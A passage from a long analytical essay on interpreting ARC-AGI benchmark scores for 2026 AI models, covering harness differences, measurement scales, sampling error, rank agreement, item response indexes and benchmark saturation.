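|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% (or 79%) | 97.7% | 16.5 points (or 18.7) |
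| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Sources disagree about Fable's Standard score. Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released in December gives 81.2%, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79%. The figures could come from different runs or effort levels. ARC Prize's results list doesn't settle the question because it has only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, 97.72% for Fable. Fable leads by at least 8.7 points with either figure.

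The harness behind the 97.72% isn't listed, but it must be the Provider Adapter, because both reported Standard scores are far lower and the list's entries for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon all match their Provider Adapter scores. The entries for Sol and Opus 5 date from July and come from the older official test. Comparing Opus 5's 30.16% with GPT-6's 99.95% therefore means comparing results from two kinds of test. For some other models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (72.44%), the harness can't be determined from the list.

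The results fit a clear lead for Fable under the Standard harness and a near tie under the Provider Adapter better than they fit two opposite rankings. Fable's Standard lead is about five or six whole games. Its deficit under the Provider Adapter is 2.3 points, which is little more than one game and could easily be luck.

Gemini 4 Argon is an even better example. It scores about 30 points below Fable on the Standard harness but almost the same on the Provider Adapter. Perhaps Fable writes more useful notes, while Argon and the two Astra models depend more on private reasoning. The scores alone can't confirm this, but they do show that playing the games well and playing them well from notes are partly separate skills.

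### A common interface or a tailored one

The case for the Standard harness is that it treats companies alike. If each provider could choose its own software, a higher score might come from a better model or from better engineers, and readers couldn't tell which. The simple interface also makes a model's weaknesses easier to see. Anyone can read the harness's notes, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

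But the same interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, and its products keep it too. Removing that reasoning after every move puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for and that its users would rarely encounter. A low Standard score may then reflect a poor fit with the interface more than a failure to understand the game.

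The Provider Adapter harness avoids much of this problem, but it measures the model and its memory software together. For someone choosing a product, that is an advantage, since they will use both. It is also a smaller drawback than it may seem because, as The Next Web notes, the features are documented, any developer can use them, and they contain no knowledge of the games. Zeng and colleagues' software is much further from a test of the model alone, because its designers built a method for ARC-AGI-3 into it.

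The Provider Adapter is probably the fairer of the two for comparisons with people. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and AI the same way as far as possible, and its human testers also kept their earlier reasoning.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under fixed rules, provided it uses equivalent features of each company's interface. A model that does well only with its provider's software can still work out unfamiliar games, but it may not do so in a product that lacks that software's features.

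### What to publish with a score

Most disagreements over ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 came from missing information about the test. A published score needs at least the following details:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version and task set | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones |
| Harness, with its version or date | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% or 98.6% |
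| Exact model and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness scored between 17.5% and 62.7% |
| Tools, such as running code | The result then belongs to the model and its tools together |
| Number of runs, and which ones counted | Zeng and colleagues reran weak games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score |
| Cost, limits and unfinished games | A spending limit can turn unplayed games into failures |
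| Who ran the test | Outside developers can test only on public games, which they can study beforehand |

With these details, Astra's best Standard result would read: "GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the test once, using the September 2026 Standard harness with no code or web search. The run cost $26,098 at retail prices."

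## Ranking model generations by their scores

People often use scores to rank models against each other. This is a more modest use than comparing models with humans, because it doesn't require settling whether any model reasons like a person. But reports of a new score usually also suggest *how much* better the new model is than the last one, and the percentage of puzzles solved is poor evidence for that.

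### Four kinds of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts measurements by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | also the order | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
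| Interval | also equal distances | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | also ratios, with a true zero | multiplying by a positive constant | length |

An ARC percentage fits two rows of this table, depending on what it is used to measure. It is on a ratio scale when used to count solved tasks, because 114 tasks are exactly twice as many as 57, but it is ordinal at best when used to measure ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* explains that counting gives more than an order only if the things counted are all the same size, and right answers differ in size because some questions take much more ability than others.

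Stevens suggested checking whether a scale still serves its purpose after all its values are squared. If it does, it isn't an interval scale. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, GPT-6 95.0% and GPT-6.2 95.8%. Squaring these scores gives 85.6%, 90.3% and 91.8%. The order is the same, but the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 grows from 2.5 points to 4.7, and nothing about the models determines which gap is correct.

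ARC-AGI-3 squares each model's action efficiency before averaging, which can change how models rank. Suppose two games count equally. Model X matches the human baseline in one and needs five times as many actions in the other, so its efficiencies are 1 and 0.2. Model Y has an efficiency of 0.7 in both. Y is ahead on the plain average (0.7 against 0.6), but X is ahead after squaring (0.52 against 0.49). *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes Stevens's rule as using only statistics that don't depend on choices like whether to square. Averaging breaks this rule when the numbers are only ordinal.

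Few researchers strictly follow Stevens's rule against averaging ordinal scores. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that his terminology ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that these "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results, and he saw no point in outlawing them. He advised care in drawing conclusions from them, which seems about right for ARC scores too.

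### Ten tasks, two mixes

Suppose three models take a test of ten tasks. Model A can solve only the easy tasks, B the easy and medium ones, and C everything except the very hard ones. The designers then replace four medium tasks with hard ones.

| | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|
| Easy / medium / hard / very hard tasks | 3 / 5 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 5 / 1 |
| Model A | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 80% | 40% |
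| Model C | 90% | 90% |
| Step from A to B | 50 points | 10 points |
| Step from B to C | 10 points | 50 points |

With the first mix, B looks like the breakthrough and C like a minor update, but the second mix reverses this. The models are the same both times, and so is their order of A, B, C.

The order stays the same because each model can solve everything that the weaker ones can. A model D that is good at easy and hard tasks but fails the medium ones would score 40% on the first mix, far behind B, and 80% on the second, far ahead of B. The order therefore holds across different mixes of tasks only if the models have roughly the same strengths in different amounts.

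On the real benchmarks too, which of two gaps between models is larger can depend on the version of the test. On ARC Prize's results list, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is 30.8 points ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on ARC-AGI-1, but only 8.4 points ahead on ARC-AGI-2. Higher up the list, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads xAI's Grok 4.7 by 8.3 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 27.8 on ARC-AGI-2.

### How much luck is in a score near 95%

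A score can also be off because of the particular tasks in the set. If the tasks are a random draw from a large pool, the usual measure of this luck is the standard error:

```
standard error  =  √( p · (1 − p) / n )

p = 0.95, n = 120:   √( 0.95 · 0.05 / 120 )  ≈  0.020, or 2.0 points
```

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* the number of tasks. About two thirds of such draws would give a score within one standard error of the model's score on the whole pool. For OpenAI's last three main releases, ARC-AGI-2 gives:

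| Model | Score | Tasks solved, of 120 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 111 | 2.4 points |
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 114 | 2.0 points |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 115 | 1.8 points |

Each newer model scored higher, but GPT-6.2 solved only one more task than GPT-6. If each model had taken its own random set of 120 tasks, the difference between those two would have a standard error of 2.7 points, more than three times the difference. Even the 3.3-point rise from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 would be only slightly larger than its standard error of 3.0.

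GPT-6.2 did solve one more of these tasks, but the standard error matters for the claim that it would also do better on new ones.

### Comparing two models task by task

All models take the same 120 tasks, so treating their scores as independent wastes information. The standard way to compare two models is McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed.

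The published totals for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 would fit this invented split:

| | GPT-6.2 solved it | GPT-6.2 failed it |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 solved it** | 112 | 2 |
| **GPT-6 failed it** | 3 | 3 |

The models differ on five tasks, and GPT-6.2 wins three of them. If the models were equally good, each of the five would be like a coin toss, and GPT-6.2 would win three or more half the time, so the result doesn't show that it is better. Pairing the results by task lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.7 to 1.9 points, but a lead of one task is still too small to separate the models.

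By this test, a lead of fewer than six tasks on ARC-AGI-2, or 5 points, can never meet the usual standard of one in twenty, so no task-by-task data is needed to rule it out. The best case for a model with a lead of four tasks is that it solved four tasks the other model missed and missed none that the other solved. That is as likely by chance as four coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight. Five tosses all land the same way one time in 16, and six do so one time in 32. Eight other models on the results list, including GPT-5.6, are less than 5 points from GPT-6.2.

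A larger lead can still be statistically insignificant if each model solved many tasks that the other failed, so readers need the individual task results to judge it. ARC Prize publishes these for its public testing of the grid puzzles, which should at least allow the comparison on public tasks. If the models' results still differed on about 4% of tasks, confirming a lead as small as 0.8 points would require about 2,300 tasks.

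Small steps can still be good evidence when taken together. Between June and November 2026, the results list has 12 steps from one version to the next within a product line, such as Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash. (This leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol, which belongs to a cheaper tier than GPT-6 Astra.) The ARC-AGI-2 score rose in 11 of the 12. If the scores were pure noise, 11 or more rises would happen about three times in a thousand.

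Grok is the exception. Version 4.7 scored 61.4%, down from 67.1% for version 4.6, although it improved on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3. The drop is about seven tasks and may well be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is 6.2 points without pairing the results by task. Chance clearly doesn't explain the rise from 60.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 84.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in just over three weeks.

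### One run per model

Models also answer differently from one run to the next, and ARC Prize runs each test once. Suppose a model solves each of six tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the rest. Its score will then vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 tasks, or 1 point, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

Technical failures add to this. Since ARC Prize counts missing outputs as wrong, one request that never came back could cost 0.8 points.

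Reporting the best score from several settings also tends to inflate a model's result when each setting is run only once. The results list apparently does this for GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3, since the score shown comes from high effort rather than maximum effort. If a model has six equally good settings and each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the six will be about 1.3 points too high on average, while the score of a model with only one setting won't be inflated this way.

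Repeating the runs would remove only some of the luck. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, lists a physics test with 40 questions that each model takes five times. Repetition averages out the model's own variation, but the questions stay the same, so a model that happens to suit those 40 will score too high in all five runs.

The ARC-AGI-3 results list can't be used to rank model generations, however many runs there are, because it mixes scores from different harnesses. EconoTimes reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. The list shows the higher one and omits the lower one, which is the only one of the two that comes close to being comparable with GPT-5.6's score.

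### Orders that outlast scores

Evidence from image recognition supports trusting the ranking of models more than their scores. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the field's main benchmark in the 2010s. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure and retested existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but the programs stayed in almost the same order. The better programs lost less accuracy, so the gaps between programs widened.

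*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a more extreme test. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, meant to match ImageNet only in size. They trained the well-known models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

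He doesn't think this stability automatically carries over to language models. The ImageNet programs were all trained on the same data, while today's models are trained on different and mostly secret data, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He also worries that in rankings that combine many tests, adding weak models can change the order at the top.

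Ranking models by their average place across tests can reverse the order of two models when others are added. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests. A places 1st, 1st and 2nd, so it ranks above B. Then two weaker models join, which beat A but not B on the third test and come last on the other two. A's places are now 1st, 1st and 4th (an average of 2), while B's are still 2nd, 2nd and 1st (an average of 1.67), so B ranks above A. Adding models doesn't change a model's ARC score, because the score depends only on that model's own answers.

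### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal preparation distorts the rankings, giving every model the same preparation should correct them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They first tested the models as they were. Then they trained each model on each benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark, which took 1,464 training runs.

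Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, tau rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before the training and about 88% after it, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

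Two mathematics benchmarks agreed little better than unrelated benchmarks when the researchers tested the models directly (0.55), but much better after the models received equal training (0.84). So a good part of the apparent difference in models' abilities seems to come from differences in their training.

These results come only from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and mostly from multiple-choice benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks have "ARC" in their names, but there it stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. The method ranks models by what they could do after further training, which is more useful to someone who plans to adapt a model than to someone who will use it unchanged. It also requires access to the models' weights, which rules out the leading commercial models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts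 in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets similar agreement without training data by letting models adapt during the test, but this also changes the model.

### How well ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 agree

For ARC, anyone can calculate the agreement from the results list. As of late November 2026, it had 37 models with scores on both grid versions, which makes 666 pairs. In 60 of these, the two models tie on at least one version. In the other 606, the versions agree on which model is better 561 times and disagree 45 times. Kendall's tau, in the variant that corrects for ties, is 0.81. (The more common rank correlation, Spearman's, treats the steps between ranks as equal, which Stevens pointed out is already more than an order.)

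That is high, and higher than the average for Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks even after equal training. But the two versions have the same format and the same designers, so they are much more alike than those benchmarks were. The 37 models also range from 1.9% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and a model at the top of that range would outscore one at the bottom on any sensible test.

Twelve of the 37 models scored close together on ARC-AGI-1, between 87% and 92%. Among their 60 pairs without ties, 32 have the same order on both versions and 28 have the opposite order, and tau drops to 0.06. Within this group, the order on ARC-AGI-1 barely predicts the order on ARC-AGI-2. This is expected from sampling error, since 100 tasks give a standard error of about 3 points in this range.

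The order of models on ARC is stable when their scores clearly differ, but the order of models with similar scores is largely luck. The same is probably true of most leaderboards, though readers tend to care most about the close comparisons.

### ARC's order and broader indexes

Two organisations publish a single number for a model's general ability. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, currently of nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge, none of them ARC. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates one ability from dozens of benchmarks, including ARC. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, give values for three models that were competing in September 2026:

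| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 166 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 162 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 164 | 66 |

Each column has a different order. Fable comes last on ARC-AGI-2, second on Epoch's index and first on Artificial Analysis's. The two indexes' rankings differ from each other about as much as they differ from ARC's, partly because the indexes have different components. Epoch also calculates separate scores by field. Astra leads Fable overall but trails it in software engineering, where it scores 164 to Fable's 167, so an index that gives more weight to programming will favour Fable.

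A large gain on one benchmark may be weak evidence of gains on others. From Sol to Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness rose by 55 points, but the Artificial Analysis index didn't change.

In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). On ARC-AGI-2, the order is GPT-6.2, GPT-6, Gemini, Fable and Opus. Five of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both lists, which is what chance would produce on average. But only three tasks separate the highest and lowest of the five ARC-AGI-2 scores, which is too small a difference to rank the models or contradict the index.

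A model's index score can also change because the tests in the index change. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in September and about 57 in November because the index had moved to a new version with different tests. After a smaller update in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly but rankings stayed largely the same, much as they did in the ImageNet studies.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

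### Item response models

A ranked list looks the same whether the newest model is slightly better or vastly better, so it can't show whether AI progress is speeding up. That requires comparing the size of this year's gains with last year's. People who want to measure the distance between models usually use item response theory, which test makers developed for education so that students who take exams of different difficulty can get comparable marks.

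The idea is to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this formula:

```
expected score  =  1 / (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))
```

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI value), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

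For the benchmark that Epoch lists as ARC-AGI (presumably the first version), the difficulty is 145.4 and the slope is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 has a capability 4.6 above the difficulty, and 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.966), or 72%. Repeating this for equal steps in capability gives:

| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 48% | |
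| 150 | 72% | 24 points |
| 155 | 88% | 16 points |
| 160 | 96% | 8 points |
| 165 | 98% | 2 points |

If the formula is right, the same improvement in ability raises a score by 24 points in the middle of the benchmark's range but by only 2 points near the top. This is a good reason not to treat shrinking score gains as evidence that progress is slowing.

The formula that converts percentages to ECI points also magnifies errors near the top. In the middle of ARC-AGI-1's score range, one extra task out of 100 corresponds to 0.2 ECI points. Going from 97.5% to 98.5%, which is also one task, corresponds to 2.5. The conversion doesn't make the scores more precise, so near the top a single lucky answer looks like a real advance.

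### Joining benchmarks on one scale

One benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, so Epoch combines scores from many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which relies on models scored on more than one benchmark.

Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on X, which under the formula puts it one unit above A, and 50% on Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. Model C has only taken Y and scores 73%, so it is one unit above B and two above A, although A and C have never taken the same test. The formula also predicts that C would score 88% on X.

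Real data are never this consistent, so a computer finds the values that fit all the scores best. The first version of the index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index later grew to 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, because scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for estimating it.

The data don't determine the unit or zero point of the ECI scale. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes, or adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, would leave the predictions unchanged. These are the changes Stevens allows for an interval scale. Epoch fixes both the unit and the zero point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an ECI of 160 does not mean twice the capability of an ECI of 80, just as 20 °C is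 not twice as warm as 10 °C.

### When the distances mean something

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. More exactly, under the formula, equal gains in ECI multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. On ARC-AGI, every 10 points multiply the odds by about 8, from about 1 to 3 at an ECI of 140 to nearly 3 to 1 at 150 and more than 20 to 1 at 160.

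Counting this as two equal steps is partly a convention. Someone who measured ability by the odds themselves would say the second step was eight times as large as the first, and predict the same scores. But it is an empirical question whether the odds grow by a constant factor on each benchmark, and whether one capability value per model can predict scores on all the benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their statistical model explained about 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than it predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Score differences between models from the same company may therefore be more meaningful than differences between companies.

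The assumption of a single ability looks especially doubtful for ARC. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the one ability with four and adds human results to the data. Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a test of visual physics formed their own group, labelled "fluid intelligence" in the post, separate from scientific knowledge and long practical tasks. A single scale failed partly because most people find ARC easy and hard science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true of many models.

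The four-way split is less certain than the case against a single ability. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced the same four groups only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the one before. Still, if ARC measures something partly separate, a model's ECI and its progress on ARC-style tasks are poor guides to each other. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would fit this, with a gain of 55 points on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness and 4 on the ECI.

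Another assumption is that a benchmark is equally hard for every model of the same ability. This is false when some models have been trained for the test, and Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others. Many scores also come from outside sources that tested different models under different conditions. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same.

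The best evidence for the distances comes from outside the index. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given success rate. Ho and colleagues' capability values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this time, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When Epoch launched the index, 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Equal steps on the index therefore roughly match equal numbers of doublings on a scale that researchers built quite differently.

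The ECI is much more informative than a difference in percentages when models are far apart. For example, it is reasonable to say that the models of 2026 are further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was ahead of o3. For close rivals at the top, the ECI gives little more than a ranking, and often not a reliable one. In Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 161 with an interval from 158 to 169, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's score of 159 and interval from 156 to 166.

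The same caution applies to claims about acceleration, which depend more than any others on the distances between scores. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units per year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units per year afterwards, on the paper's original scale. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time.

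## Judging whether a benchmark can still rank models

A benchmark can rank models only while their scores on it differ, and that period may now last just a few months. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and no commercial model did well on it for five years. ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Blog*, and GPT-6 Astra scored within a tenth of a point of the maximum in early September.

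### Room at the bottom of the scale

Two models get different scores only if one solves a task that the other doesn't. When nearly every task is too hard for all the models, their scores bunch near zero, which test makers call a floor. One sign of a floor is that newer models don't reliably beat older ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Matching the human baseline on the first level of one six-level game adds only about 0.09 percentage points to the total (1/21 of one game in 55). A model could therefore get Opus 4.6's score by doing this in about six of the 55 games, and Grok's by doing it in about one. A player can sometimes win a first level by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.18%, well below the older Opus 4.6, which suggests that the order of these scores meant very little.

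When models all score at or near zero, their scores don't show how close each one came to succeeding or why it failed. Models seemed unable to play the game cd82, for example, until GPT-5.6 Sol finished it with OpenAI's memory settings. For Sol at least, lost memory had caused much of the problem.

The squared scoring formula widens this floor. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation chose it because an unsquared ratio would give half marks for taking twice as many moves as a person, which it considered too generous. Squaring spreads out the scores of models that play nearly as well as people but squeezes together the scores of those that play badly, as all of them did at launch.

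Scores slightly above a floor can also come from something other than the ability being tested. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen, and the foundation describes its approach as a wide search that might hit a winning combination by chance. The preview used different games, so its scores can't be compared directly with the launch scores, but the result shows that this kind of search can gain several points.

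### Room at the top

In ARC Prize's results list for late November 2026, ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share the highest ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%. The earliest is Claude Fable 5, listed in June, and the latest is GPT-6.2, listed in November. Their ARC-AGI-1 scores therefore show no progress over those five months, but their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%. Seven of the ten also have ARC-AGI-3 scores, which range from 35% to 100%, although these may come from different harnesses.

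This is a ceiling, and it hides any difference between models that can already solve nearly everything. It can also hide mistakes in the test. If each of the ten models had an independent 1.5% chance of failing each of the 100 tasks, each model would have a 56% chance of failing at most one, and some would almost certainly have scored 99% or more. More likely, they all fail the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. In that case the real maximum is 98.5%, and we shouldn't expect a better model to exceed it.

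A ceiling only matters for models that have reached it. Among weaker models, ARC-AGI-1 still produces large gaps:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 10.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| Inkling | 79.5% | 36.5% |

ARC-AGI-2 also separates models that score close together on ARC-AGI-3. Eight models on the list score below 6% on ARC-AGI-3 but range from 52.6% to 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. The older versions are probably still useful for choosing between small open models, though not for choosing between the leaders.

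### What a sudden jump hides

Scores can also jump from one end of the scale to the other so quickly that the benchmark is hardly ever useful for ranking models. This has partly happened to ARC-AGI-3, and the way its games are scored contributes.

Suppose a model plays six-level games as efficiently as the human baseline, and has the same chance of passing each level that it reaches. Failing a level ends the game, and later levels have more weight. Its average score is then:

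| Chance of passing each level | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 96% |

Going from 30% to 50% adds 6 points to the score, while going from 70% to 90% adds 39. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. In this simple model, those scores correspond to passing 48% and 90% of the levels reached. That is still a big improvement for two months, but the level-by-level change is from one in two to nine in ten, not an eightfold increase. (Real models don't play at exactly the baseline's efficiency, and some games are harder than others, so these percentages are only rough.)

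A jump between two scores therefore doesn't show how the ability developed. It may have grown steadily for a year while the score stayed near zero, or it may have appeared with one new training method. Results for each level would help distinguish these cases, as would scores for the intermediate versions that companies test but never release.

### An index of saturation

Saturation is the state in which the best models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number and calculated it for 60 text benchmarks. They take the scores of the five best models and ask how large the gap between the first and the fifth is compared with the uncertainty in the scores:

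```
standard error of the gap   SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ),   m = √n

compression                 R  = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index            S  = e^(−R²)
```

Here *s₁* and *s₅* are the best and fifth-best scores, and *n* is the number of test questions. The index is 1 when the five models are tied and near 0 when their scores are clearly apart. It uses the square root of *n* because otherwise a few very large benchmarks would look unsaturated however close the scores were.

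The study didn't publish these values for the three ARC versions, but anyone can work them out from the published scores:

| Test | Best and lowest score compared | Index | Index if m = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% and 98.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% and 93.8% | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| ARC-AGI-3, top of the results list | 100% and 97.5% | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness (four models) | 81.2% and 49.8% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
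| ARC-AGI-3 at launch (four models) | 0.5% and 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation of 0.9 or higher "very high". By that standard, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 can no longer reliably rank the top models, while ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness still can. The ARC-AGI-3 figures are less reliable because its games aren't scored as a simple share of right answers.

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. The formula gives ARC-AGI-3 at launch nearly the same value as ARC-AGI-1 now, although models were failing almost everything on ARC-AGI-3. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish the two cases in words, using "stagnation" when the best models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. But the formula uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so readers have to look at the scores themselves to tell the cases apart.

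The labels also change easily. When the researchers replaced the square root of *n* with *n* itself, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept their label. ARC-AGI-2 would drop from "very high" to "moderate".

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among benchmarks up to two years old and 55% among those over five years old. I expected a larger difference, and this one wasn't statistically significant on its own, although age stood out when the researchers considered all the factors together.

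Test size was the other factor that stood out. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but I would put little weight on this because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of questions. For the same scores, a larger test automatically gets a lower index.

The study found no benefit from keeping the questions secret, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude much. Secrecy mainly protects against memorized answers anyway. The study also says ARC-AGI had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, and attributes this to the experts who wrote its tasks. By November 2026, that was no longer true of either grid version. Expert authorship may delay saturation, but any delay on ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two years.

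Akhtar and colleagues don't think saturation is always bad. If a test is valid and many models score near the maximum, those models can do the task. It is fair to say that leading models can now solve puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1. How much of that ability comes from practice is a separate question, and it is harder to answer now that scores have little room to rise.

### Enough tasks, spread over the range

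Even if a benchmark leaves room for higher scores, it is of little use for ranking models with similar scores if chance decides their order. This happens when scores differ by only a few tasks, as they do at the top of ARC-AGI-2, where nine models are within 5 points of one another. A larger set of tasks would help. In ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, adding games helps more than adding levels, because a player who misunderstands a game will probably fail all its remaining levels. The semi-private set has at least 330 levels across 55 games, so chance affects its scores more as it would on a test with 55 questions than on one with 330.

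New games take a lot of work. The foundation tried out 414 candidates on people and ended up with 135 games in its three sets. Inventing games was a bigger obstacle than paying testers, and the developers say that coming up with ideas often took more effort than programming them. Paying all 486 testers for one session each would have cost between $56,000 and $68,000 before bonuses, not much more than the $49,791 cost of the most expensive GPT-6 Astra run.

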